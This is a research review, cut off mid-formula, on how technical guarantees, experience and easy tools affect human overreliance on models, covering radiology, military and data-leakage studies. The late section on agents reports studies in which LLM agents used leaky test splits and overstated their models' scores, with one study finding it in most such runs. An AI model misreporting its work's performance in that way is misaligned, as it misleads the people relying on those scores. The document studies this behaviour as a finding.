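The verbal assurance adds a comparison that Eriksson's experiment lacked. If it raises reliance as much as the proof does, people are responding to reassurance in general rather than to mathematics. Some participants should get the same descriptions without the test result, since the work on jargon predicts that a proof will influence them more.

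Half of each group would then see cases from the original source, and the other half would see cases that had changed enough to make the model less accurate. Without this step, the experiment could not distinguish overreliance from a healthy increase in trust. Suppose a participant disagrees with the model on 100 yes-or-no cases, and seeing the proof makes the participant switch to the model's answer on 40 of them instead of 30. If the model is right on 70 of the 100 cases, the ten extra switches gain the participant seven correct answers and lose three. If the cases have changed and the model is right on only 40, the extra switches gain four and lose six.

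The researcher would record switching separately for right and wrong advice, and count correct final decisions. Participants would also estimate how many of the next 100 recommendations will be right. Subtracting the true number from that estimate measures overtrust directly, separately from overreliance. The researcher could also use the estimates to see how many people misread "within 5 points of the best" as "at most 5% wrong". Only some participants should learn the model's record halfway through, so that the study can compare people who soon see outcomes, as a doctor might, with people who never do, such as an admissions officer.

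The experiment would need roughly 400 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of Eriksson's. Testing whether an effect of that size appears only under certain conditions, such as when no test result is available, would take about four times as many people in total, or around 3,100.

Existing studies give some reason to expect that learnability guarantees have a small effect on trust, which fades once people see the model's record. Stated accuracy had that pattern, and it is much easier to understand than a learnability theorem. However, someone who has seen a model fail can easily conclude that its 90% accuracy figure was wrong, while a theorem sounds like something experience cannot overturn. If people think of proofs that way, they may explain away the first few failures, and the effect would last longer than the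 accuracy experiments suggest.

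## Whether limited expertise makes overtrust worse

The argument about guarantees depends on the assumption that people who cannot check a proof will trust it too much, and that people who can check it will not. Eriksson found that a nonsense equation did not impress readers with technical degrees, which offers some support for this assumption. But most experiments in which people receive wrong advice compare them on some other kind of expertise.

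Expertise in the task is the ability to do the job without the model, such as reading a scan. Expertise in machine learning is knowledge of how models work and fail. People need expertise in statistics or proof to see which cases a theorem leaves out. A radiologist with 20 years' experience may never have heard of distribution shift, and the engineer who built the radiologist's software may be unable to find a tumour. Knowing the task helps people notice that a particular answer is wrong much more than it helps them see that a theorem doesn't apply.

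### Experience with the task

The largest differences between novices and experts come from medical imaging. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the system appear reliable. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong. The most experienced group had practised for more than 15 years on average, according to Inside Precision Medicine.

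| Radiologists' experience | Mammograms rated correctly after a correct suggestion | After a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the veterans were right more than twice as often as the beginners, but they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong.

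A hospital might not notice this difference while its model was working well. If the model were wrong on 5% of mammograms, and radiologists responded as they did in the experiment, beginners would rate about 77% correctly and veterans about 80%. If distribution shift raised the model's error rate to 30%, the figures would be about 62% and 71%. Experience would matter most once the conditions behind a guarantee no longer held. But radiologists in practice might become more suspicious as the errors mounted. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also cautions against applying the experiment's results directly to practice because the AI system was simulated.

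In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study of brain scans, nine readers assessed 20 cases with and without AI. Where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings when working alone, but in only 7 of 30 with the AI. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The three groups did about equally well on these scans when working alone, so experience seems to have protected against the AI's false alarms. With so few readers, one unusual person could have changed a group's result considerably.

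Even a few years of training may reduce overtrust. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 residents (doctors still training as specialists) at two levels of radiology training. The odds of automation bias at the higher level were about a tenth of those at the lower level. The cases were written descriptions, not images, and the study calls for larger samples to confirm the result.

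The pattern is less clear in comparisons between specialties. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor received correct advice on six X-rays and wrong advice on two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI system.

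| Response to the two pieces of wrong advice | Radiologists | Internal and emergency doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis both times | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Correct diagnosis both times | 28.3% | 17.3% |

The radiologists clearly did better, but they were already better at reading X-rays. Every doctor in the experiment received advice, so nobody can tell how many of these mistakes the doctors would have made without it. Gaube and colleagues also compared each group's accuracy with correct and with wrong advice. Radiologists did about 40% better with correct advice, and the other doctors about 38%. On that measure, the quality of the advice affected the radiologists just as much as the other doctors. The less specialized doctors may have made more mistakes mainly because they knew less about X-rays, not because they were more inclined to defer.

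The radiologists also rated advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI system, but their diagnoses were no less affected by it. If a hospital surveyed its radiologists and found them sceptical of AI, it could wrongly conclude that they were checking the AI's output carefully.

### Knowledge of machine learning

People who know a little about AI may overtrust it more than people who know nothing about it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether aircraft belonged to their own military or to an enemy. Participants gave an answer, usually received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers scored each participant's AI background using a two-question quiz, how much the person had heard about AI,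 and whether they had used it or written programs.

In the fitted model, people who scored lowest on knowledge of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people with middling scores and fell to 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn connect this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little skill overestimate how much they have. In the raw averages, switching peaked near the average score, so the people who relied on AI most knew about as much about it as a typical member of the public.

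The curve is weaker evidence of overreliance than it looks, because the researchers decided at random whether each recommendation was correct, so changing an answer was often right. There were also few people at the top of the scale, as only 25 participants answered both quiz questions correctly. A more informative result comes from people who had done badly in the practice rounds. Among them, the share of AI-prompted changes that corrected a mistake, instead of introducing one, rose from about half to nearly 70% as AI background increased. At least in this group, people who knew more about AI were better at deciding when to follow its advice.

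Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with the 702 civilians in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. On the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. On trials where the advice was wrong, the estimates, adjusted for differences between the groups, were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

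The cadets scored much higher on AI background, averaging 0.41 compared with 0.25. But once the analysis accounted for which group people belonged to, neither AI background nor practice-round scores had a detectable effect on whether they followed wrong advice. Something else about the cadets seems to have protected them, perhaps their training in making decisions, or whatever led them to West Point in the first place. The two surveys also took place in different years, 2022 and 2025, and public experience of AI changed a great deal in between. Kahn and colleagues favour the explanation that military education and exposure to AI helped, but acknowledge that they can't prove it.

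The experiment also tested assurances about the source of a recommendation, which are closer to guarantees. Some recommendations came from a source that had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task, and others from a source still in testing. Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time after the stronger assurance and 4.6% after the weaker one. For the matched civilians, the figures were practically the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust, and preferring a tested system would usually be sensible outside a laboratory. In this experiment, though, the tested source was no more likely to be right, so the better-informed cadets responded to a meaningless assurance that made practically no difference to the civilians.

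Knowledge of machine learning may matter more than knowledge of the task for understanding technical information about a prediction. In *When Does Uncertainty Matter?*, McGrath, Mehta and colleagues (2020) measured the two separately. Their 190 participants estimated apartment rents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, saw a model's estimate, and revised their own. Participants counted as having expertise in the task if they had lived in the area, and in machine learning if they had worked with it many times or on a large project.

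Most participants also saw a curve showing how likely different rents were. Some curves were narrow, meaning the model's estimate was fairly certain. Others were wide or lopsided, or had two peaks with very little probability at the estimate itself. On average, people who saw a curve ended up $49 closer to the model's estimate than people who saw none. Even the two-peaked curve, which was a reason to doubt the estimate, brought people closer to it.

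People with a strong machine-learning background changed their estimates most when the curve was narrow, as they should. Everyone else showed no clear trend. This suggests that people without that background responded to the presence of technical information but not much to its content. However, only nine of the machine-learning experts saw the narrow curve, and McGrath and colleagues measured agreement with the model rather than accuracy. Former Cambridge residents made better first guesses and changed them less, but finished about as close to the model as everyone else.

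### When professionals overtrust their own tools

People who build models for a living also overtrust assurances about them. Some of the best evidence concerns interpretability tools, which help explain how a model makes its predictions. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using two such tools and surveyed another 197 to learn whether the tools helped them find common problems with models. The data scientists tended to overtrust the tools, according to a summary by Jude (2020).

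*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) later tested the effect directly by giving some of 119 machine-learning practitioners access to interpretability tools. Practitioners with the tools spent about a fifth as much time on the task and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model than those without them. They had the training to investigate for themselves, but the tools seem to have made that feel unnecessary. The researchers attribute this to bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough.

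A proof could also encourage overtrust in a builder who is able to check its premises. Checking whether a hospital's records are independent, or whether its patients resemble those in the training data, takes time, and a builder who sees a theorem in the documentation may assume that somebody has already done it. Greater proficiency may help a little. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) observed and interviewed 23 data scientists and found that curiosity drove the novices' use of interpretability tools, while efficiency and caution drove the experts'. Efficiency and caution can conflict when a deadline is close.

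### People who ignore good advice

Limited skill can also lead people to use a model too little, especially if they think they are good at the task. In *I Can Do Better Than Your AI* (Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues, 2019), 529 people played a game in which three diners repeatedly split a restaurant bill equally. In any single round, each diner gains by ordering the expensive lobster, but all three do better if everyone orders the cheap hot dog. The other two diners were simulated, and an assistant could advise the player on what to order.

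Before playing, participants rated their familiarity with games of this type and then took a test on the rules. Those who claimed more familiarity tended to score lower. They also said they trusted the assistant more, but they followed its advice less.

Following the advice would have helped most players. They made the best choice 59% of the time on average, compared with 78% for an error-free version of the assistant and 60% for a version with large deliberate errors. Schaffer and colleagues suggest that some players believed the advice was good but thought they could do better. Others may have been polite about the assistant when asked.

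The researchers also showed some players an explanation of each recommendation. Only the quarter of players who claimed the least familiarity followed the advice more often when given explanations, about 40% of the time instead of about 30%. Among the quarter who claimed the most, explanations didn't increase use of the advice, and they made players less aware of what was happening in the game. So novices who recognize their inexperience may respond to the same assurance differently from those who don't.

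Doctors can also gain little from good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) reported a randomized trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases, some with a language model and some with only their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had the model would have benefited from relying on it more, at least on these cases, and a warning against overtrust could have made their results worse.

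The title of another X-ray study, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, suggests that less specialized doctors may have the most to gain from AI. Wrong advice often harms them most, too. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that juniors and non-specialists more often agree with wrong AI output. So it would be a mistake to keep AI away from novices simply because they are more easily misled. Whether they benefit overall depends on how often the model is right and how much worse its errors are than the errors it prevents.

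The West Point study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. These figures can't be taken literally, because only about half of the trials included correct advice and people would have had to reject nearly all of it. The count seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. It is still unclear whether the cadets' resistance to bad advice also led them to miss good advice.

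### Whether training helps

If people overtrust models because they don't understand them, a course on AI should help. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the output critically. They then diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

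| Measure | Error-free recommendations | Three of six recommendations wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the errors lowered the doctors' reasoning scores by an average of 14 percentage points. That average includes the three cases with sound advice, so if the whole drop came from the flawed cases, it was about 28 points on each. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that using ChatGPT was optional and that about 70% of the doctors used it.

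The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not eliminate overtrust among these doctors. It can't show whether the training reduced overtrust, because every participant had taken the course. Untrained doctors might have lost 25 points, or the same 14. The training may also have helped doctors use sound recommendations. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more from language models when they also receive AI training.

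A second trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with optional ChatGPT recommendations, three of which were deliberately wrong. For help at the moment of decision, half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard tests, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. The researchers computed the rating by averaging scores from three language models from different families.

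Doctors with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The study design doesn't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the case-by-case warning. The warning probably accounts for most of the improvement, because a single overall figure doesn't show which three recommendations are wrong. The warning will fail when the three models share a mistake, as models often do, and it could then make matters worse by marking a wrong answer as reliable.

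The two trials used different doctors and different versions of ChatGPT, so their scores are not comparable. But the second result suggests that trained doctors can catch more errors if they get a cue about where to look, since knowing that language models make mistakes isn't enough to locate a particular one.

### Reading "guaranteed" without the premises

None of the clinical experiments tested whether people could follow a proof, but another experiment, with 175 adults, came a little closer. Participants compared the sizes of large crowds and identified similar-looking animals with the help of a model's recommendations. They trusted wrong recommendations even on tasks they usually got right, and already knowing a lot about machine learning did not prevent this. The results suggested that skill in mathematics and logic may be as important as knowledge of machine learning, which fits Eriksson's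 finding about technical degrees.

Suppose a hospital tells its staff that the alarm rule from the earlier example is guaranteed to be within 5 percentage points of the best rule of its kind. A doctor with long experience on the ward may not know whether the hospital's records satisfy the premises. But the doctor doesn't need to understand the guarantee to notice that a patient looks very ill while the alarm is silent, or to act on that conflict. The mammography results suggest that experienced doctors would act on it more often than beginners, though far from always.

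Expertise makes less difference when the doctor has no good way to check the answer. A radiologist can look at a scan again, but no doctor can check in advance whether a patient will get worse next week. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. For such predictions, even a senior doctor may have to rely on what the hospital says about the model, and a doctor who can't interpret the guarantee is then in much the same position as a beginner.

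The rent experiment tentatively suggests how such a person would respond. If people without technical training react to the presence of a guarantee but not to its content, a certified error limit of 40% could reassure them as much as one of 17%. Stating the guarantee's premises in technical language would not help them much, and might even make the guarantee more impressive.

The effect would probably vary between people. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, hearing that an AI system had been extensively tested had a substantial effect on people whose general trust in AI was above the median, but little effect on those below it. If the word "guaranteed" works the same way, it will mostly add to the confidence of people who already think well of AI, and do little to reassure doctors who don't trust a good model enough.

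## Whether guarantees and easier tools widen misuse by builders

The argument about builders holds only if a guarantee leads someone who can't check its premises to train or deploy a model when they otherwise wouldn't have. Software that makes models easy to build could have the same effect without any theorem.

### From a theorem to a default setting

Decision trees make a good test case, because the theorem is simple and the software is widely used. A tree asks a series of questions about a patient, such as whether a warning sign is present, and makes a prediction at the end of each path. The textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David gives a bound for trees that use yes-or-no signs. With probability at least 1 − δ, every tree satisfies

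true error ≤ training error + √( ((n + 1) log₂(d + 3) + ln(2/δ)) / 2m )

where n is the number of questions and end points in the tree, d is the number of signs and m is the number of records. Take the hospital with 20 signs and 15,330 records, and let δ be 1%. For a tree with eight end points, the true error is at most 5 percentage points above the training error. For a tree with 3,000 end points, the margin is 94 points. The theorem covers both trees, but it is only useful to someone who builds the small one.

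Scikit-learn, a popular Python library, grows a decision tree one question at a time, choosing whichever looks best at that point. The usual agnostic guarantee doesn't cover this step-by-step search, because it is for a method that finds the best-fitting model in H, which the search can miss. The library's user guide mentions this limitation and also warns about overgrown trees. But unless the user sets a limit, the program keeps splitting the records until each end point contains only one outcome or the records can't be separated further.

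In *Talking Trees*, Yakushev, Shutova and colleagues (2025) compared trees built with this default to trees whose size and other settings they had tuned on separate validation data. The tuned trees did better on 16 of 17 small datasets. In predicting which blood donors would give again, for example, the default trees scored 0.55 and the tuned trees scored 0.70, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

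On records of 1,699 heart-attack patients, the default trees had a log loss of 6.89 and the tuned trees 0.54. Lower is better, and log loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A fully grown tree gives almost every patient a probability of 0 or 1, and it would score about 6.89 if it were wrong about a fifth of them. A doctor using it would see near-total certainty even when the tree was wrong.

Nobody oversold a theorem at any step here. The program worked without the textbook's bound or the user guide's warning. Tuning limited the tree's size using a test on held-out data, not the theorem.

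Privacy software is different because people use it for its guarantee. Kulkarni (2026), in *Early Discoveries of Algorithm II*, points out that theorems often leave constants, thresholds and other settings unspecified. These settings don't affect the formal statement, but somebody has to choose them before the code can run.

One of Kulkarni's examples shows how easily that choice can go wrong. A company wants to publish the phrases its users type without exposing any individual. It counts how many users typed each phrase, adds random noise to the counts, and publishes the phrases whose noisy count passes a threshold. A builder might lower the threshold for phrases that somebody actually typed, so that fewer of them are lost. Removing a single user can then change a phrase's threshold. In one case, this changed the probability of a published result by a factor of more than 651, compared with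 at most 1.2 when every phrase has the same threshold. The altered program would publish more real phrases, and an ordinary test of its output would not reveal the loss of privacy.

### What builders get wrong

The best measurements of builders' errors come from science, where other people can inspect the work. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, gathered evidence on data leakage, in which a model's test score benefits from information that the model won't have in real use. They found 22 papers documenting such errors in 17 fields, affecting 294 studies. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a running list by the same researchers, had grown to 41 papers, 30 fields and 648 affected studies by May 2024. The error rates in individual reviews vary widely:

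| Field (year of review) | Studies examined | Studies with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Law (2023) | 171 | 156 |
| Radiology (2022) | 50 | 39 |
| Computer security (2022) | 30 | 22 |
| Clinical epidemiology (2019) | 71 | 48 |
| Neuroimaging (2021) | 122 | 18 |

These figures don't give an error rate for science as a whole, because people are more likely to review a field where they already suspect trouble. But most reviewers read only the papers, not the code, so they probably missed some errors. The computer security figure suggests that general technical skill is not enough to prevent leakage. Narayanan admits to several failures of this kind in his own work.

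Leakage often happens when a builder handles training and test records together. For example, a hospital might have 50 patients, an outcome no more predictable than a coin flip, and 1,000 yes-or-no measurements unrelated to the outcome. By luck, the best measurement will match the outcome for about 36 patients. A builder who chooses it using all 50 patients and then tests it on half of them will see an accuracy of around 72%, but it will be right only about half the time on new patients.

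Leakage can also come from an input that reveals the answer. One study used blood-pressure drugs as an input for predicting high blood pressure. In other studies, the test cases differ from the cases the researchers want to know about. Kapoor and Narayanan mention a study that used images of the same patients for both training and testing, and an autism study that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

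Learning theory would have helped the builder recognize the meaningless measurements. With 1,000 candidates and 50 patients, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 35 percentage points at 99% confidence, so the builder could claim only that the accuracy is at least 37%. The calculation would not reveal the blood-pressure mistake, because the drugs do predict the recorded diagnosis.

To find out how much leakage matters, Kapoor and Narayanan reanalysed research on predicting civil wars. Of the 124 papers their search found, 12 met their criteria and came with complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and these were the only four that claimed complex machine-learning models were better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. Three had filled in missing values incorrectly, and the fourth had used inputs that stood in for the outcome. Once Kapoor and Narayanan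 corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the other, their lead on a 0-to-1 measure of how well a model ranks cases fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

All four papers had appeared in leading journals, and according to Princeton University, nobody could have found the errors by reading the papers. The authors presumably knew a great deal about civil wars, which might have helped them question an individual prediction, but this knowledge did not prevent mistakes in preparing the data.

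### How practitioners handle assumptions

People who build models for a living know that they are making assumptions. For *Talking About the Assumption in the Room*, Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 practitioners for about an hour each about how they identify and handle assumptions. The researchers chose them from 52 volunteers, mainly for their experience, and 13 were engineers or data scientists. Participants also commented on passages from the documentation of three large language models. The sample is small and mostly from richer countries, and the interviews covered assumptions of every kind, not just the premises of theorems.

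Participants generally looked for bad assumptions only after something surprised them. One technical lead described a team that begins to suspect leakage when a model does much better than expected. That will catch some leakage, but only if the builder has a realistic idea of what a good score is. Several civil-war papers claimed near-perfect prediction, and Kapoor and Narayanan think AI's success at tasks such as image recognition has given researchers unrealistic expectations. Other bad assumptions cause no surprise. If a model predicts the cost of care when the hospital wants to know who is sickest, its test score can look ordinary.

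Record-keeping was informal too. Some participants noted assumptions in a log of software changes, and documentation rarely changed after someone had dealt with an assumption. One technical lead admitted forgetting what the notes meant. A lead data scientist who uses language models goes straight to the technical documents and benchmarks, and treats the accompanying safety reports as "terms and conditions". Even if these teams received a guarantee with all its premises stated, they probably would not check them.

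One participant liked the idea of a plug-in that would check every assumption automatically and give a score. Such a tool might catch errors, but it would also give builders another number they might trust without knowing what it covers.

### Proof or convenience

Kapoor and Narayanan attribute the appeal of machine learning in science partly to off-the-shelf tools that let people create models without expertise. They give five reasons for its failures there: unrealistic expectations, hype, a lack of expertise, a lack of common standards, and code that other people can't rerun. None of these involves a theoretical guarantee. This is their informed judgement, and they didn't measure why people adopted the methods, but the rest of the evidence points the same way.

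Some of that evidence concerns automated machine learning (AutoML), software that chooses and tunes the model. *An Empirical Study on the Usage of Automated Machine Learning Tools* (2022) cites interviews suggesting that these tools make experts more productive and open the field to beginners, though full automation is impractical. *AutoML in The Wild* (2023) summarizes earlier findings that performance figures and visualizations increase users' trust. *Fits and Starts* (2021) cites two studies in which accuracy figures alone were not enough, and another in which people became less confident in a model after working with it, even when their guidance had made it more accurate. So builders, like the decision-makers in the earlier experiments, seem to respond to test results and to their own experience of the model, but none of these findings concern proofs.

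Few of these studies observed non-specialists, the people the argument is about. In *Trust in AutoML* (2020), four graduate students in computer science had 30 minutes with each of four commercial products that require no programming, and were asked to think aloud while building models from a dataset about the Titanic. In *A Neophyte With AutoML* (2021), Bezrukavnikov and Linder took a beginner's point of view, but they reported only their own experience of trying three tools on banking data from a competition. Searches have found no study that follows non-specialists' models into use and counts how many fail.

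If guarantees drew in many unqualified builders, methods with strong guarantees should be popular. Kulkarni observes that provable algorithms have reached fewer users than their potential usefulness would suggest, because fitting them to real data and constraints takes so much expertise. The optimizer Adam kept its users even though its convergence proof was wrong. Theorists have designed some methods to be safe for unskilled users, but most builders will choose whatever comes with the software they already have.

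Easier tools therefore look like the main cause of misuse by builders, and guarantees look like a minor cause at most. Privacy is the most likely exception. A hospital can test a model's accuracy on its own patients, but ordinary testing can't establish that a data release is private against every possible attack, so the builder has to rely on a proof. The label "differentially private" could well lead a firm to release data it would otherwise have withheld, and the assurance is false if the firm has altered the threshold.

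### Models built on request

AI agents make building a model even easier, because the user only has to describe what the model should do. Yakushev and colleagues gave a language model some data, a short description of the task and a set of tools for editing decision trees. Each tree took at most about ten minutes and 30 cents to produce, and the agent's trees did better than both the default and the tuned scikit-learn trees on 16 of the 17 datasets. For someone with no training, the agent would be a big improvement on scikit-learn's default. But the researchers had withheld the test data from the agent, and a beginner may not know to do that.

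They also show how an instruction in plain language can go wrong. For a task about school performance, they asked the agent to make its tree as gender-neutral as possible. The largest gap between a gender's rate of positive predictions and the overall rate fell from 9.9% to 6.9% of the overall rate. But the largest gap for groups defined by parents' education, which the instruction didn't mention, rose from no more than 9.9% to 20.4%. Someone who checked only for gender bias would have thought the instruction had worked.

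According to the paper's impact statement, letting domain experts build models without expertise in machine learning risks "proliferating models built without proper validation", and organizations should review such models before deploying them. Authors rarely mention the risks of wider access. The warning doesn't concern guarantees, because the paper doesn't prove any.

They add that users might deliberately specify criteria that disadvantage protected groups. A learnability theorem would contribute almost nothing to such misuse. A lender who wants to exclude certain applicants needs data and software, and can see whether the model works by looking at whom it rejects. A theorem might help the lender defend the model to a regulator, since the lender could truthfully say that it is provably close to the best predictor of past decisions, even if those decisions were discriminatory. But a high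 test score would help just as much, and more people would understand it.

Agents also make the leakage mistakes that people make. In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026), agents built prediction models and stated how well they expected them to perform. Each outcome covered 20 days and overlapped with those of neighbouring periods, so agents that tested their models on randomly chosen periods were using cases the models had partly seen. In 26 of the 28 runs where agents did this, they claimed a score more than 0.2 above the model's actual score. When instructed to leave a gap between training and test periods, agents never overstated the score by more than 0.049. Users can easily give that instruction, but only if they already know about the problem.

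*LeakBench* (2026) found similar behaviour in clinical risk models. In its experiments, an optimizer that used no language model and only searched for a higher score also tended to favour inputs that would not be available when a doctor needed the prediction. Bad judgement by a language model is therefore not the only cause. Any system that keeps whatever raises its score will tend to keep such leaks unless something checks for them.

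### Guarantees that nobody present can judge

So far, easier building and theoretical guarantees have mostly come separately. Kulkarni's system, Algorithmist, combines them. Some of its agents devise algorithms, write proofs and turn them into code, while others review the results. Kulkarni asked it for ways to group data that would protect privacy, follow simple rules and come close to the best possible grouping. It returned new algorithms, each with a proof and a paper describing it.

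Kulkarni, who works on algorithms professionally, is "not a clustering expert" and acknowledges that some results may already be known. Kulkarni looked over several proofs carefully and believes the approach is right, but nobody has verified them line by line. A hospital manager who made the same request would be much less able to judge the results. Nearly all the early drafts had serious faults, including bugs, incomplete proofs and exaggerated claims, and most results took about ten rounds of review. A user who stopped after the first round would have a convincing document that was probably wrong somewhere.

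One reply is that a system that can write a proof can also check one, including whether its premises hold. Algorithmist offers some support for this. Using a counterexample with three items, it found an error that human experts had missed in a privacy proof published in 2020, in a paper Kulkarni co-wrote. A further test showed that the code also failed to provide the promised privacy. The faulty method had performed better in experiments than the alternative with a valid proof, so a builder comparing the two would have had good reason to choose it until Algorithmist exposed the error.

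Proof-checking software such as Lean can determine whether a proof is valid, and other automated checks can test some of the proof's premises. *MLE-STAR* (2025) describes a model-building agent with a leakage checker that inspects the data-preparation code and rewrites it if test data have leaked into training. LeakBench's audit traces the origin of each input and rejects the model if it can't trace one. Nobody has yet compared the audit's decisions with those of independent experts.

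These checks depend on what the checker can see. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested whether a language model could detect leakage in the work of automated research systems. The model was right 45.5% of the time when given only the finished paper, which is worse than a coin toss, and 80% of the time when also given the code and activity logs. A buyer who receives only a report and a proof has similarly little to check, so an AI reviewer would not help much unless the seller also handed over the code.

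A checker with full access can still miss flaws. *Tampered ML* (2026) planted flaws in machine-learning research designs and asked language models to find them. Human validators reviewed 79 of the cases that all three of the strongest models missed, and judged that 52 contained a real and consequential flaw. Newer models may miss fewer.

An agent can check the files for duplicate patients or for an input recorded after the outcome, but it can't check every premise this way. It can't work out from old records, for example, that the hospital will open a new ward next year or that staff have changed how they code diagnoses. It could ask a manager, who could answer without any mathematical training. *Designing Accessible and Rigorous ML Experiments* (2026) describes a tool for beginners that works a little like this, advising them on matters such as leakage and the choice of test data while they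 build.

Users who pay more may get more protection. In the financial experiment, Anthropic's Sonnet used the leaky test in 18 of its 35 runs on the less prescriptive versions of the task. The more expensive Opus did so in 5 runs, and Fable, which cost 15 times as much per run as Sonnet, never did. Several of the Opus and Fable agents identified the leak without a hint. A user who had never heard of leakage would have seen only that Sonnet was cheaper and faster.

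## High-stakes cases in which people relied on a model's assurance

Experiments can isolate the effect of an assurance, but participants risk very little by believing it. In the cases below, people lost savings, jobs or their liberty, or could have lost a child or a life. Nobody controlled the conditions, so it takes more work to find out what the assurance contributed. Four questions help:

- What was the assurance, and did it come from a theorem, a test or a legal rule?
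- Who relied on it, and what did they know?
- Did they rely on the model because of the assurance?
- What else explains the harm?

### How a formula turned risky mortgages into AAA securities

A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) divides the risk of a pool of loans or bonds into layers of claims, called tranches, which the bank that creates it sells to investors. The bottom tranche takes the first losses and pays the most interest. The top tranche loses money only if a large part of the pool defaults, so its safety depends on whether the loans tend to default together. Suppose 100 loans each have a 2% chance of default, so the expected number of defaults is two. If the loans are independent, 30 defaults are practically impossible. If they all depend on the same event, there is a 2% chance that all 100 default.

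Li (2000), in *On Default Correlation*, set out a way to model this dependence using a Gaussian copula. With a rating added at the end, it works like this:

1. For each borrower, estimate the probability of default by any given date.
2. Translate each borrower's default date into a position on a bell curve. If the chance of default within five years is 2%, a default in that period corresponds to a position below −2.05.
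3. Assume that the positions of all the borrowers follow a joint bell curve, with a chosen correlation between each pair.
4. Draw many random sets of positions, translate them back into default dates, and count how often the losses reach each tranche.
5. Give the tranche the rating that matches this frequency.

The correlation chosen in the third step can greatly change a contract's value. One of Li's examples is a contract that pays a dollar if any of five companies defaults within two years. It is worth about 58 cents if the companies are independent and 16 cents if they are perfectly correlated.

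The method rests on Abe Sklar's 1959 theorem that any joint distribution can be split into the separate distributions of its variables and a copula that links them. But many copulas are compatible with the same separate default probabilities, and the theorem doesn't show which is right. Li wrote that the problem "has no unique solution" and recommended copulas as a convenient approach. Both the choice of the bell-curve copula and the correlation used in it were assumptions.

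The rating agencies mostly used a simpler model, related to Li's, that covers whether a borrower defaults within a period but not when. *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011) traced how they applied it to CDOs made from mortgage-backed securities, which are tranches of pools of home loans. Standard & Poor's assumed a correlation of 0.3 between two securities backed by the same type of lending, and Moody's figure was similar. These securities had rarely defaulted, so there was little data for estimating a better figure. According to one of MacKenzie's interviewees, Standard & Poor's took the figure from its model of companies in the same industry, where it had chosen 0.3 partly to keep its ratings consistent with an older procedure.

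A formula that Oldrich Vasicek derived for large pools of identical loans shows how much depended on this number. MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *'The Formula That Killed Wall Street'*, give it in a form equivalent to

P(L > x) = 1 − Φ( (√(1 − ρ) × Φ⁻¹(x) − Φ⁻¹(p)) / √ρ )

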